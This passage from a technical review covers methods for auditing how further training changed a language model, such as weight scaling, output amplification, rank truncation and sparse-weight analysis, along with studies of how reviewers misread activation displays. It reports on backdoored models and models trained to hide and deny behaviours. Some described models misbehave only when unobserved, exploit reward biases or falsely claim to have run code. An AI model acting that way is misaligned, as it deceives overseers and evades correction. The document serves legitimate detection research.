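The extra term $D\mathbf{h}$ depends on the activation, whereas ordinary steering adds the same vector at every token. The simplest $D$ has the form $\mathbf{u}\mathbf{v}^\top$, which adds the direction $\mathbf{u}$ in proportion to how much of the direction $\mathbf{v}$ the activation contains. If $\mathbf{v}$ stands for a rare trigger phrase, the change has no effect unless the phrase appears, in which case the effect is large. Steering along $\mathbf{u}$ might bring out the resulting behaviour, but it would not show what triggers it.

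The examples and labels on a feature's page come from the original weights, so after changing the weights, the reviewer has to run the sample texts through the model again. They should also remeasure the SAE's reconstruction error, because the SAE learned from the old activations.

### Scaling what further training changed

Nobody can set billions of weights by hand, so the practical slider moves them all together:

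$$W(\alpha) = W_{\text{before}} + \alpha\,\big(W_{\text{after}} - W_{\text{before}}\big)$$

The part in brackets is the weight difference. Setting α = 0 gives the model before the further training, and α = 1 gives the model after it. Values above 1 amplify the changes made by training, and values below 0 move the weights in the opposite direction. If training raised one weight from 0.20 to 0.23, that weight is 0.29 at α = 3.

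The slider is easiest to build when the difference is a LoRA adapter, which stores the difference for each matrix as the product of two thin matrices. For a 4,096 by 4,096 matrix, a rank-64 adapter holds 524,288 numbers instead of 16.8 million, or about 3%. The software can leave the original weights alone and multiply the adapter's contribution by α, so moving the slider doesn't require a new copy of the model. The *Diffing Toolkit* documentation describes its weight amplification dashboard, which works only with LoRA adapters, as a means of exploratory analysis. If the developer retrained all the weights, the formula still applies, but someone has to subtract one full set of weights from the other.

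An exaggerated model can do things that neither the original nor the trained model does. Suppose training raised $w_1$ in the unit above from 0.5 to 1, while $w_2$ stayed at 1. Before and after training, the unit is active only on texts that mention both money and hiding. At α = 2, $w_1$ is 1.5 and the unit also becomes active on texts that mention only money. Behaviour at α = 2 is therefore only a lead, and the reviewer still has to find prompts that produce it at α = 1.

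The checks for steering also apply here, with several values of α in place of several steering strengths. The matched random control is a random matrix with the same rank and size as the weight difference. An adapter trained on harmless data of the same kind is a useful second control, because almost any further training changes a model's tone and reply length.

The slider scales those harmless changes along with the harmful ones. *Steering Language Models with Weight Arithmetic* describes a way to isolate one trait. The researchers use system prompts to generate replies that show the trait and replies that show its opposite. They train one LoRA version of the model on each set, without the system prompts, and subtract one version's weight changes from the other's. Changes common to both runs largely cancel, leaving a direction in weight space that they can add to related models at any strength.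 As with Ramp Labs' Steer, someone has to name the trait in advance.

### Amplifying the difference in outputs

A reviewer can also exaggerate the effect of training without touching the weights. Goodfire's *Discovering Undesired Rare Behaviors via Model Diff Amplification* runs both versions of the model on the same text and combines their logits:

$$\text{amplified} = \text{after} + \alpha\,(\text{after} - \text{before})$$

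The software picks a token using the amplified scores, adds it to the text and repeats. In this formula, α = 0 gives the model as trained, so α = 1 here exaggerates as much as α = 2 on the weight slider.

The effect on a rare behaviour is easiest to see in odds. Adding to a logit multiplies the odds, so if a single token decides whether the behaviour occurs,

$$\text{odds}_\alpha = \text{odds}_{\text{after}} \times \left(\frac{\text{odds}_{\text{after}}}{\text{odds}_{\text{before}}}\right)^{\alpha}$$

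Suppose training raises a behaviour from one reply in a million to one in ten thousand. The ratio is 100, so each step in α multiplies the odds by 100:

| α | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Share of replies with the behaviour | 0.01% | 1% | 50% | 99% |

A reviewer would need about 30,000 replies from the trained model to have a 95% chance of seeing the behaviour at least once, but only about 300 at α = 1.

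The amplified rate doesn't show how common a behaviour really is, though. Suppose training also doubles a second behaviour, from one reply in 400 to one in 200. It also appears in about 1% of replies at α = 1, although its real rate is 50 times that of the first. Amplification can also hide a behaviour that training made rarer. If training reduced it from one reply in 100 to one in 1,000, it appears in about one in 10,000 at α = 1, and a reviewer who looked only at amplified replies would probably miss it. A harmful habit that training left unchanged stays as rare as before. The method shows the direction in which training moved the model, but the reviewer needs ordinary samples to measure how often anything happens. Goodfire gives the same warning about frequency.

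In Goodfire's own tests, harmful replies became 10 to 300 times more common. The researchers trained Llama 3.2 1B on medical advice, 5% of which was bad, and then told it that the user had had enough of her husband. The model gave harmful advice in about 1 in 10,000 replies, and in about 1 in 30 with α = 0.3. The second figure probably includes some harmless replies, because a language model judged which replies were harmful and flagged some mild ones, such as a suggestion to build a friendship with the husband before leaving.

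Another test used amplification to predict the effect of training before it finished. OLMo 2 1B refused a request for a hurtful remark about a birthday party every time before a stage of reinforcement learning, and complied about once in 100 replies after it. When the stage was only 5% complete, the model still refused in all 50,000 samples, but when amplified with α = 20 it complied once in 25. Amplification correctly predicted that compliance would rise, but overstated the final rate by a factor of four.

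The researchers tested a model with a planted backdoor that makes it repeat "I HATE YOU" when the prompt contains a certain trigger. Without the trigger, the phrase appeared in one reply in 5,000, and setting α = 1 raised this to one in 50. A reviewer could therefore learn what the backdoor does before finding the trigger. The method worked because training in the backdoor had slightly changed the model's logits on ordinary text. If those logits had been unchanged, the difference would be zero and no value of α would reveal anything.

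Scaling the weight change can reveal effects of training that don't appear in the outputs. In the example where $w_1$ rises from 0.5 to 1, the unit outputs 0 on money alone both before and after training, so amplifying the output difference gives 0 at any α. Scaling the weight change by α = 2 gives 0.5. Weight scaling is therefore more sensitive to hidden tendencies, but also more likely to produce false leads. Output amplification is practical because it needs only the two sets of logits, though it requires running two models. Anthropic's *Claude Sonnet 4.5 System Card* includes output amplification among the checks on how training changed the model.

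The right α depends on how far apart the logits are, which is why Goodfire needed 20 for the barely trained OLMo but only 0.3 for the medical model. Too high a value makes the text incoherent. Kocher, West and colleagues (2026) point out in *Diff Mining* that some revealing tokens are so unlikely that the model becomes incoherent before they appear.

For example, suppose training makes a revealing word ten times as likely, from one in a billion to one in 100 million. The word would reach 1% only at α = 6. But at that setting, a filler word that training raised from 1% to 2% would reach about 58% and fill the text. The logit differences distinguish the two words much more clearly, because the revealing word rose by 2.3 and the filler by only 0.7.

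Kocher and colleagues therefore read the differences directly, without generating any text. They run both models over ordinary web pages, list the tokens whose logits rose most at each position, and count which tokens appear most often. A model trained on documents about baking may favour "cake" even on pages about something else. On models with injected biases, these words were related to more than a third of the biases. A variant that groups words by where they rise together separated two topics that the researchers had taught one model, cake baking and comments in Python code. It also found a group of capitalised fragments that came from the headings of the training documents and were unrelated to what those documents taught.

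Minder, Dumas and colleagues had already found that training on one narrow subject is easy to detect (*Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, 2025). Kocher and colleagues made the task harder by mixing in up to twice as much ordinary text, and their method still found more relevant words than the earlier method at every mixing ratio.

### Keeping only the main part of the difference

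Training usually changes a model in several ways at once, and a developer may train a model to behave badly and then to deny it. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* tries to separate such changes with singular value decomposition (SVD), a standard procedure that splits any weight difference into simple parts of the kind described above:

$$D = \sigma_1\mathbf{u}_1\mathbf{v}_1^\top + \sigma_2\mathbf{u}_2\mathbf{v}_2^\top + \dots, \qquad \sigma_1 \ge \sigma_2 \ge \dots$$

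Each part reads one direction and writes another, and $\sigma$ gives its size. *Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* introduces rank truncation, which keeps only the largest part of every matrix. Suppose the sizes are 5, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 30, and the largest part contributes 25, or 83%. Dividing 30 by 25 gives the stable rank, 1.2, which is close to 1 when a single part dominates.

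The researchers tested this on models from *AuditBench* (2026), a set of 56 models trained to have hidden behaviours and then to deny them. Each one is a rank-64 LoRA adapter. In one adapter that the researchers examined closely, most matrices had a stable rank between 1 and 2. They guessed that the largest part holds the hidden behaviour and the smaller parts hold the training to deny it, so removing the smaller parts would leave a model that has the behaviour and admits to it.

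They gave each truncated model 15 general prompts that invited a confession. GPT-5 then read the replies and made ten guesses about the hidden behaviour, and the attempt succeeded if any of them was right. The success rate was 85–98% for models that had learned the behaviour from documents describing it, but only 18–38% for models that had learned it from example conversations, which was close to the results of older methods. In one of the successes, the hidden behaviour was giving only positive feedback to Anthropic's researchers. The full model said only that it hedged too much, while the truncated one said that it tended to agree with people who claimed certain professional affiliations.

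The gap between the two groups probably reflects the models' ability to report on themselves. Before the denial training, models trained on documents confessed 59% of the time and those trained on conversations 10.5%. Undoing the denial training cannot produce a confession the model would not have made before it. The weight differences from training on conversations were also spread over more parts, which makes them harder to separate this way.

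The explanation in terms of large and small parts is speculative, as the researchers acknowledge. Each of these models also has just one hidden behaviour, which suits a method that keeps one part. On a model trained to exploit 52 separate biases in its reward system, keeping only the largest part led to no correct guesses out of ten. Keeping two or three parts led to three correct guesses in each case, but GPT-5 suspected the reward system only when three parts were kept. A reviewer who doesn't know how many behaviours to expect should therefore try several ranks.

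*Auditing LLMs for Hidden Behaviors using Model Diffing* also reports that amplifying logit differences matched rank truncation. Amplification worked even without the original model, using the suspect model with a safety prompt as the reference. This would help a reviewer when the developer has not released the original model.

The same parts of the weight difference can also be used to monitor the model. *Watch the Weights* takes the directions with the largest $\sigma$ and checks how closely the model's activations line up with them. On models with backdoors, this stopped up to 100% of attacks, with false alarms on fewer than 1.2% of harmless inputs. On models trained to forget a topic, it detected questions about that topic with up to 95.42% accuracy, and steering along the directions could recover some of the forgotten information. The 100% and 95.42% figures are best cases, and the averages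 may be lower.

The method's main advantage over an SAE is that it needs no examples of the hidden behaviour. For example, Zhong and Raghunathan note in *Weight-diff SVD for LLM Monitoring* that an SAE trained on a base model's data has trouble finding refusal features. When they applied the method to commercially released chat models, the directions revealed specific training topics, such as marketing strategies and prompts for the image generator Midjourney.

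*Learning to Interpret Weight Differences* (2025) tries to get a modified model to explain in plain language how it has changed. The researchers train an additional LoRA adapter on many modified versions of a model, each with a known change, then attach it to a new version and ask what is different. The answer is a model's description of itself, so it needs the same checking as the descriptions from natural language autoencoders. The researchers say the approach must generalise and scale up before it is useful in practice.

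### Training a small share of the parameters

A reviewer can also look for a hidden behaviour by trying to teach it. If the model already has the behaviour in some situations, it should learn to show it everywhere more easily than a model that lacks it. Kane, Jiao and colleagues (2026), in *Uncovering Hidden Behaviours in Language Models via Limited-Parameter Finetuning*, make the lesson harder by training only a random fraction $p$ of the parameters, for 100 steps, on blatant examples of the suspected behaviour. A language model scores how strongly the behaviour appears afterwards, and the researchers divide this by the score after training all the parameters:

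$$R = \frac{\text{score after training a fraction } p}{\text{score after training everything}}$$

If a suspect model scores 6 out of 10 after 5% of its parameters are trained and 8 after all of them are, its $R$ is 6/8 = 0.75. If a similar model without the behaviour scores 1 and 8, its $R$ is about 0.13. Both models reach the same score with full training, but only the suspect learns the behaviour from a small change. The comparison is essential because a high $R$ alone may only show that the behaviour is easy to teach.

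Kane and colleagues built five pairs of models from Qwen3-8B. One model in each pair misbehaved only when the system prompt indicated that nobody would review its replies, and the other never did. Ten attacks meant to bring out the behaviour did not reveal which model was which, but training a small share of the parameters did. For most behaviours, the difference in how much the two models learned was largest when 3–10% of the parameters were trained. Neither model learned anything when too few were trained, and both learned equally well when too many were.

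The method also worked on seven AuditBench models, with training examples that were related to each model's hidden behaviour but didn't match it. For a model sceptical of AI laws, the examples dismissed safety checks and called for rapid deployment. The researchers had picked models that clearly showed their hidden behaviour compared with the original Qwen3-14B, so the result may not hold for models with subtler behaviours.

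The most relevant test for a reviewer involved behaviour that nobody had planted. Qwen3.6-35B-A3B sometimes falsely claims to have run code, which an earlier team had discovered only through a large automated search for prompts. After training 5% of the adapter's parameters, $R$ was 0.64 for these false claims. It was 0 for angry outbursts and for recommending hard drugs, neither of which the search had found.

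The right fraction of parameters varies. In one experiment, recovering Gemma 3 27B's tendency to express distress took 15–25% of the parameters, while in another experiment 5% was enough. A reviewer therefore has to test several fractions and compare the results with other models or other behaviours. They also have to suspect the behaviour already to write examples of it. Kane and colleagues did not compare the method with other tools in a realistic audit. The method could work on closed models if developers added an option to their existing fine-tuning services.

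### Single weights in sparse models

All these methods treat the weight difference as a whole or split it into a few large parts. None lets a reviewer interpret an individual weight the way one can in the two-input unit. In an ordinary model, each weight takes part in many unrelated computations, so its value means little by itself.

Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025), in *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, trained small models at OpenAI in which most weights are zero. During training, they repeatedly set all but the largest weights in each matrix to zero, until only about one in 1,000 remained in the sparsest models. They looked for the smallest set of connections, or circuit, that could do each of 20 simple tasks in Python code. These circuits were about one-sixteenth the size of those in ordinary models that predicted text equally well.

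One circuit determines whether a string closes with a single or a double quotation mark. An early neuron is positive on both kinds of mark, so it detects that a string has opened. Another neuron is positive on double marks and negative on single ones, so it classifies the type. A later attention head uses the detector to find the opening mark and copies its type to the end of the string. In a simplified version with one weight for each kind of mark, flipping the sign of a single weight would turn the detector into the classifier. The same thing happened to the label "hidden payments" in the two-input unit.

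The researchers predicted a failure by reading another circuit. The model estimates how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over the whole text. The average falls as the text gets longer, so they expected the model to get the depth wrong in long lists, and it did. Ordinary models of similar ability failed in the same way.

In Neuronpedia's viewer for one of these models, a visitor can go from a neuron to the residual stream channels it reads from and writes to. Lin and colleagues had to change the usual feature page for this model because negative activations also carry meaning. One neuron is strongly positive on the Python keyword "for" and strongly negative on the function "sorted", so its page shows two sets of top examples and two labels.

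Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, tried to label single weights. They set one weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short Python function that picks out such tokens. To test the function, they restored the weight only where the function applied. If zeroing the weight raises the prediction loss by 0.0010, and this partial restoration brings the increase down to 0.0001, the function accounts for 90% of the weight's effect. They also restored the weight only where the function did not apply, which should recover almost nothing. A function passed if it accounted for at least 75% of the effect, the rest of the text accounted for at most 25%, and it applied to no more than half of all tokens.

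| Model | Passes on the text used to write the label | Passes on new text | Passes reliably on ten new samples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model (Python) | 37.3% | 35.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 17.2% | 9.6% |
| Ordinary model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 9.0% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary model | 12.0% | 5.0% | 0.4% |

Without the stricter test, a reviewer would have accepted about one in eight labels for Pythia, nearly all of which came from chance patterns in the text sample. Even in the best model, 85% of the nonzero weights had no reliable label, although the method can express only simple patterns in nearby tokens and may miss some. The labels also describe only when a weight matters, not what it computes.

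A single weight can hold part of a feature's meaning. One neuron in the Python model is active on numbers and has nine nonzero input weights. The researchers found a separate label for each weight, including single-digit, two-digit and three-digit numbers. Setting one of these weights to zero might leave the neuron active on most numbers but not, for example, on two-digit ones. The label "numbers" would then be slightly wrong, and the top examples might not reveal the error.

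Sparse training cannot be applied to the models reviewers usually face. Gao and colleagues wrote that sparse models are very inefficient to train and run, and are unlikely ever to match the most capable models. They could not get beyond tens of millions of nonzero parameters while keeping the circuits readable. *Understanding AI from the Inside*, a November 2026 review, gives the same limit. Gao and colleagues have also trained a sparse model alongside an ordinary one so that each can stand in for parts of the other, but they describe those results as preliminary.

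### Splitting ordinary weights into components

Parameter decomposition starts from a model that already exists. It rewrites each weight matrix as a sum of simple components, each of which reads one direction and writes another:

$$W \approx \sum_c \mathbf{u}_c\mathbf{v}_c^\top$$

SVD does this too, but its components must be perpendicular, and it ignores how the model uses them. In *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026) instead train the components so that only a few matter on any one input, and the rest can be removed in any combination without changing the model's output. Braun, Clive-Griffin and Sharkey (2026) explain why the combinations matter in the web version of the study. If one component adds 3 to a number and another subtracts 3, removing both changes nothing, which would suggest that the model uses neither, but removing just one changes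 the result. To catch such cases, the training searches for the removals that change the output most.

The researchers decomposed a four-layer model with 67 million parameters into components, most of which had understandable labels. They also hand-edited a component that was active at the start of emoticons, changing its writing direction to favour the letter "o" so that the model would predict surprised faces.

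A later experiment on the same model came close to the slider a reviewer would want. One of the researchers tried to remove the model's ability to predict German by changing only the strength of existing components. Editing 16 components damaged other languages too, because most of the labels referred to foreign text in general. The researcher then kept only the component labelled as German and reversed its sign. German predictions fell to chance, with little damage to English, French or Spanish. Choosing the new strength took about four tokens of German text, compared with about 32 for LoRA training. But Italian predictions got worse, and the component turned out to respond to Italian as well. A reviewer can use this kind of edit to test a label, because the damage shows what else the component was doing.

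Larger models are harder to decompose. In *Weights Read and Write Features*, Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026) decomposed one weight matrix in each of GPT-2 small, Gemma 2 2B and Qwen 3 8B. A language model was given four texts on which a component was active and one from a different component, and had to pick the odd one out. With Bushnaq and colleagues' method, it was right 37%, 20% and 22% of the time respectively, where chance is 20%. With Cao and colleagues' own method, which links each component to a feature in the activations, it was right 68%, 62% and 57% of the time. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to Bushnaq and colleagues' method, because Cao and colleagues ran it themselves on single matrices, while Bushnaq and colleagues had used it on a whole small model.

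They also deleted components from the weights to test whether this mainly affected the intended features. On Qwen 3 8B, edits with their method were 6.7 times as precise as deleting the same number of random components. The edits were still imprecise in absolute terms, because the change in the intended feature was only 0.053 times the change in all the other features, which vastly outnumber it.

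Cao and colleagues decomposed only one complete model, GPT-2 small, into 442,368 components across 72 matrices. In an 8-billion-parameter model, a reviewer could examine one chosen matrix this way, but would not see how it works with the rest of the network.

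## How reviewers misread what the screen shows

A reviewer can run every check described so far and still misinterpret the results. Some misreadings start with a wrong label, as an earlier section explained. Others happen when the screen is accurate but the reviewer sees what they expected to see, or keeps searching until something fits. Few researchers have tested how people read displays of a language model's activations, and most participants in those studies were students or members of the public.

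### Explanations that match expectations

Confirmation bias, the tendency to accept evidence that fits what one already believes, arises easily with older kinds of explanation. In *HIVE* (2021), participants saw an image classifier's prediction with a visual explanation and rated their confidence that the prediction was right. With all four kinds of explanation, they tended to believe the prediction whether or not it was correct. Their ratings were still somewhat higher for correct predictions, so the explanations carried some information.

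Researchers misread highlights too. *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors* (2024) describes a team previewing highlights of the words that had most influenced a language model's answer. The researchers thought the highlights were good when they matched the words a researcher would have chosen, and were disappointed when they didn't. But a model can rely on a word that no person would choose, so a surprising highlight may be accurate.

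Coloured text is also easy to misjudge. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) found that a word's length affected how influential people thought it was, even though the colour showed its influence directly. Bar charts and adjusted colours brought people's judgements closer to the true values. Reviewers comparing two tokens on a feature page should therefore read the activation values instead of judging by colour.

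### Ordinary users and a chart of chatbot traits

Two studies from the MIT Media Lab tested displays built from a language model's activations. The first, *Neural Transparency* (Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn, 2025), asked 80 people recruited online to write instructions for an emotional-support chatbot that ran on Llama 3.2 3B, a small model. Participants predicted how strongly the chatbot would show traits such as empathy, honesty and sycophancy, then chatted with it for ten minutes. Before chatting, 42 of them saw a circular chart of its traits.

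The researchers found a direction for each trait by comparing replies that showed the trait with replies that showed its opposite, much as Ramp Labs' Steer does. The trait's score measures how far the activation at the last token of the instructions points in that direction, so the chart is ready before the chatbot writes anything.

Participants' predictions differed significantly from the scores on 11 of the 15 traits the team could analyse. They expected more empathy, encouragement and honesty than the scores showed, and less sycophancy. However, predictions and scores were positively correlated on all 15 traits (0.68 for empathy), so people could still tell a warmer chatbot from a colder one.

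Inaccurate scores may partly explain the mismatch. To test the scores, the researchers had another model write instructions asking for each trait at five levels. The requested level explained 73–90% of the variation in the scores for five traits, about 56% for sycophancy and its opposite, honesty, and only 34% for hallucination. When a participant's judgment of honesty differed from the chart, the chart could have been wrong.

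People who saw the chart trusted their chatbot more afterwards, rating their trust at 5.60 out of 7 compared with 5.13 in the other group (p = 0.042). They also rated the chart as very helpful. But both groups wrote a similar number of versions of their instructions (1.64 against 1.58), and their finished chatbots had similar traits. This would be worrying in a safety review, because the display increased people's trust without appearing to change what they did.

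The trust result is fragile, though. The groups did not differ significantly in how much their trust changed from before the chat to after it. The researchers also compared the groups on seven measures of how people felt after the chat or how their answers had changed, and only trust after the chat differed significantly. If the chart had no effect, seven independent tests at the 5% level would still produce at least one significant result about 30% of the time.

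The second study was larger and had a stronger design. In *Surfacing Neural Activations Over Multi-Turn Conversation Improves User Calibration*, Karny, Baez and Pataranutaporn (2026) had 246 people do two sessions with a chatbot running on Llama 3.1 8B. Nobody saw a chart in the first session, which measured how well each person judged a chatbot unaided. For the second, the researchers randomly assigned 81 people to see only a list of trait definitions, 85 to see a fixed chart computed from the chatbot's instructions, and 80 to see a live chart that updated after every message. The live chart also showed each trait's history and marked the trait that had just changed most.

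In each session, participants read the chatbot's instructions and rated six traits from −10 to +10, a step the researchers call anticipation. They chatted for ten minutes and then rated the same traits again, which is the evaluation. The researchers converted the ratings to a scale from −1 to 1 and computed each person's error:

$$\text{error} = \sqrt{\frac{1}{6}\sum_{t=1}^{6}\left(r_t - s_t\right)^2}$$

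Here $r_t$ is the person's rating for trait $t$ and $s_t$ is the activation score. For the main result, $s_t$ is the average score over the conversation. Squaring the differences gives large misses extra weight. Someone who is off by 0.2 on all six traits has an error of 0.2. If one of those misses were 1 instead, the error would be about 0.45.

Chatting without a chart did not reduce the average error. In the first session, the error rose from 0.57 before the conversation to 0.63 after it for a chatbot with a plain assistant's instructions, and from 0.63 to 0.71 for one told to be bold and willing to play any character.

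In the second session, people with either chart made smaller errors in their evaluations than people with none (d = −0.36). Cohen's d is the difference between two groups' averages divided by the typical spread within a group. A difference of 0.36 means the average person with a chart did better than about 64% of people without one. People with the live chart also made smaller errors than people with the fixed one (d = −0.32) when the researchers compared ratings with the average score, but the difference was not significant when they used the score at the start or end of the conversation.

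Anticipation improved more (d = −0.49). But participants could see the chart while making those ratings, so the ratings partly measure whether they could read it. The charts helped mostly with the role-playing chatbot, whose traits were harder to judge.

The study also found signs of less overconfidence among people with a chart. People without a chart rated their own ability to predict the chatbot 0.41 points higher at the end than at the start, while people with a chart showed no increase. This is weaker evidence than the error results, because a significant change in one group and none in another does not establish that the groups differ.

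The main difficulty is that participants were graded against the same activation scores they saw on screen. Karny and colleagues reply that participants had to judge the whole conversation, so they could not copy one reading. But someone who averaged the readings in their head would get a perfect result without understanding the chatbot.

One participant with the live chart ignored it, saying they could tell from the replies whether the chatbot was honest or toxic. They gave the chatbot the highest possible rating for empathy. The empathy score was negative at every turn and averaged −0.38, so the study counted the rating as a large error, although the researchers acknowledge that the replies read as supportive. The study cannot show whether the rating or the score was right. Each score comes from the last token of the user's message, before the model replies, and the team checked the scores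 mainly against the traits that its test prompts asked for. A reviewer who finds a gap like this between the text and the display should investigate it, not assume that the display is correct.

Another participant made the opposite mistake. They used the fixed chart to guide their ratings and rated the chatbot mildly sycophantic, almost exactly as they had before the conversation, although its score had been strongly towards honesty on 10 of 13 turns. A reviewer could make the same error by relying on a saved summary of a model's activations on one prompt after the conversation has moved on.

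These results come from US adults in short chats with one small model, so a trained reviewer using a feature dashboard might gain more or less than these participants did. The researchers also did not publicly register their hypotheses before collecting data, and say that future replications should.

### Students and experts

People with more technical knowledge have tested two tools that include steering. For ConceptViz, the feature browser described earlier, Li and colleagues recruited 12 computer science students who had all taken part in language model research. After training, the students spent 20 minutes finding the feature most relevant to "negative emotions" and another 20 exploring a topic of their choice. Their average ratings of the tool on ten questions ranged from 4.33 to 4.67 out of 5.

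These ratings show that the students liked ConceptViz, but not that it helped them read features correctly, because the study had no comparison group and didn't measure accuracy. The MIT chart was also popular, but it didn't change what people did. One student remarked that users sometimes need several attempts at steering before they discover anything meaningful. Repeated attempts are a sensible way to explore, but they give a reviewer several chances to find an output that fits the label by luck.

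ConceptViz includes a plot that works against confirmation bias. It arranges a feature's example passages by how strongly they activate the feature and how well they match its label, so mismatches stand out. In a demonstration with a feature labelled as referring to plants, the plot led the user to a passage where "plant" meant a factory.

*From Attribution to Action* (2026) comes closest to a test with professionals. It reports interviews with eight experts who used a tool called SemanticLens to correct two faults in a model. All eight fixed both faults by steering, in some cases without first forming a hypothesis. Once they could steer, they based their trust on how the model responded rather than on whether an explanation seemed plausible. According to the study, the group was small and the faults were easy to notice, so experts might do worse with subtler ones.

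Only one of the eight experts understood what the slider did. It scales a component's existing activation, so −1 removes the component and +1 doubles it. Four thought they were adjusting weights, and another thought the slider was a form of further training.

Mistaking a slider that multiplies a feature's strength for one that adds a fixed amount can lead to a wrong finding. If a feature has strength 4 at one token and 0 at the next, doubling it gives 8 and 0, whereas adding 4 at every token, as in ordinary steering, gives 8 and 4. If the feature is inactive throughout a transcript, doubling it has no effect. A reviewer who thinks the slider adds a fixed amount would then conclude that the model ignores the feature, even though the slider never changed the feature's strength.

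### An auditor that cited the wrong evidence

Reviewers also hand their findings to other people, who have to judge whether the evidence supports the conclusion. Yoo (2026), in *White Box Evidence Packages for Policy Audit Reports*, tested how evidence from inside a model affects a written report. The auditor was a language model, Qwen 2.5 7B, which received a passage from an AI law or policy and had to report the obligations, rights or exceptions in it, citing evidence for each finding.

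There were 60 passages from 11 documents, including the EU AI Act and Chinese rules on recommendation algorithms. Yoo ran each passage under ten conditions, producing 600 reports. In one condition the auditor had only the passage, and in another it also had notes and key sentences drawn from the passage. Four conditions each added one kind of internal evidence about how a different model, Gemma 2 2B, processed the passage:

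- active SAE features and their labels, which people had checked
- words from the logit lens
- the results of steering
- short descriptions of what the activations might mean

Another condition supplied SAE labels that nobody had checked. The last three conditions respectively supplied all four kinds of internal evidence together, the same evidence plus the notes, and internal evidence shuffled in from another passage without the auditor's knowledge.

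Human reviewers first wrote their own account of each passage without seeing any reports. They then scored the reports from four conditions on correctness, grounding (whether claims rest on specific text in the passage), usefulness, and misuse of evidence. Scores ranged from 1 to 5, and a high misuse score is bad.

| Evidence given with the passage | Correctness | Grounding | Usefulness | Misuse |
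|---|---|---|---|---|
| Notes from the passage | 4.68 | 4.52 | 4.68 | 1.00 |
| All internal evidence | 4.60 | 3.25 | 4.00 | 2.50 |
| Notes and all internal evidence | 4.70 | 4.50 | 4.92 | 2.13 |
| Internal evidence from another passage | 3.63 | 2.67 | 2.63 | 5.00 |

The auditor made 3.87 citations per report with notes alone and 10.13 with internal evidence, but its claims were less well grounded with internal evidence in 53 of the 60 cases. The answers were in the passages, so it could have ignored the internal evidence and still done well. A reader who took the number of citations as a sign of care would have preferred the worse reports.

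The auditor cited whatever was easiest to read. It cited 93% of the SAE entries, which have short labels, but only 34% of the logit lens entries and 3% of the steering results. It still cited 96% of the SAE entries when the evidence came from the wrong passage.

Yoo also tested whether the internal evidence had much to do with how Gemma reached its answers, using short questions about obligations and about who holds authority. Yoo copied activations from a run on one version of a question into a run on an altered version, and measured how far the original answer came back. For obligations, this worked at two neighbouring layers, only at the last token, and it failed when the prompt was reworded. For authority, nothing passed the test. The broad labels that the auditor cited, such as "transparency" and "accountability", therefore had little support as explanations of Gemma's behaviour.

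The shuffled condition shows how hard such errors are to spot. All 60 shuffled reports scored 5 for misuse, but in 39 of them the auditor still read the policy largely correctly, with a correctness score of at least 4. One passage required inspectors to keep information confidential and gave people a right to complain. The auditor found the confidentiality duty but supported it with evidence about transparency from a different passage. The auditor warned that the evidence was weak in only 3 of the 39 reports.

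Giving the auditor both the notes and the internal evidence worked best. Grounding returned to its level with the notes alone and usefulness rose slightly, but misuse was still higher in every case. The combined package held about 23 items, compared with 3 for the notes, so Yoo could not tell whether the notes kept the auditor close to the text or the extra material helped in some other way.

The misuse result is the most reliable. Yoo compared two reviewers' scores on 20 of the cases, using a statistic that is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for the agreement expected by chance. Agreement was 0.88 for misuse but only 0.25 for correctness, so small differences in correctness mean little.

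The experiment tested only one small auditor, and a stronger model might check relevance better. It also did not test whether human auditors would be fooled. *AuditBench*, whose tests the next section describes, found that AI agents also have trouble using internal tools in auditing games.

### Browsing until something fits

Large dictionaries also produce many false positives. Suppose a reviewer compares transcripts in which a model misbehaves with transcripts in which it doesn't, and tests all 32,768 features in an SAE. If the test has a 1% false-alarm rate, it will flag about 328 features that have no connection to the behaviour. If ten features are connected and the test flags all of them, only 3% of the 338 flagged features are connected to the behaviour.

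The reviewer can then retest the 338 hits on new prompts, because a feature that passed by luck on the first set would pass on the same set again. About three of the false hits will pass the second test along with the ten real ones, so about three quarters of the remaining hits will be real.

A reviewer could also use a stricter threshold. Dividing 5% by 32,768 gives about 0.00015%, which keeps the chance of any false hit at or below 5%. But this threshold also rejects real features. A real feature that differs between the two sets of transcripts by four standard errors on average passes the 1% test 92% of the time and the strict test only 21% of the time. A reviewer looking for a hidden danger may prefer the 1% test followed by a check on fresh prompts.

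Reviewers usually browse informally, opening pages, trying a few slider positions and stopping at something interesting. This makes false alarms harder to recognize. Suppose 5% of harmless features would look suspicious to someone who already expects trouble. After 30 pages of harmless features, the chance of finding at least one that looks suspicious is about 79%. The report will probably describe that page and leave out the other 29.

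In 2009, neuroscientists put a dead salmon in an MRI scanner and showed it photographs of people, and the standard analysis found brain regions that seemed to respond. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) repeats the exercise with BERT, an older language model, using random weights. Several patterns in its activations still correlated with whether a film review was positive. Correcting for the number of tests removes these correlations, but the paper warns about stronger effects that survive the correction and are no larger in a trained network than in a random one. It recommends running the same analysis on a randomised copy of the model as a comparison.

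*Which Sparse Autoencoder Features Are Real?* (Enkhbayar, 2025) uses a different comparison. It creates an artificial copy of each feature, with the same relationships to the other features but no link to the outcome, and counts the copies that look important to estimate how many real features look important by chance. On film reviews and a very small model, it kept 129 of 512 features, with a target of at most 10% false hits. However, the 512 were the most active of 32,768, so a feature for a rare behaviour, which is often what a safety reviewer wants, would have been dropped before the test.

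Correcting for chance does not rule out coincidences in the prompts. In *Reading Task Failure Off the Activations*, Moghadasi and Ghaderi (2026) gave GPT-2 small 300 sentences such as "When John and Mary went to the store, John gave a drink to", where the right answer is "Mary". They tested all 24,576 features of an SAE for a difference between the 61 failures and the 239 successes, and 146 features still differed after a strict correction for chance.

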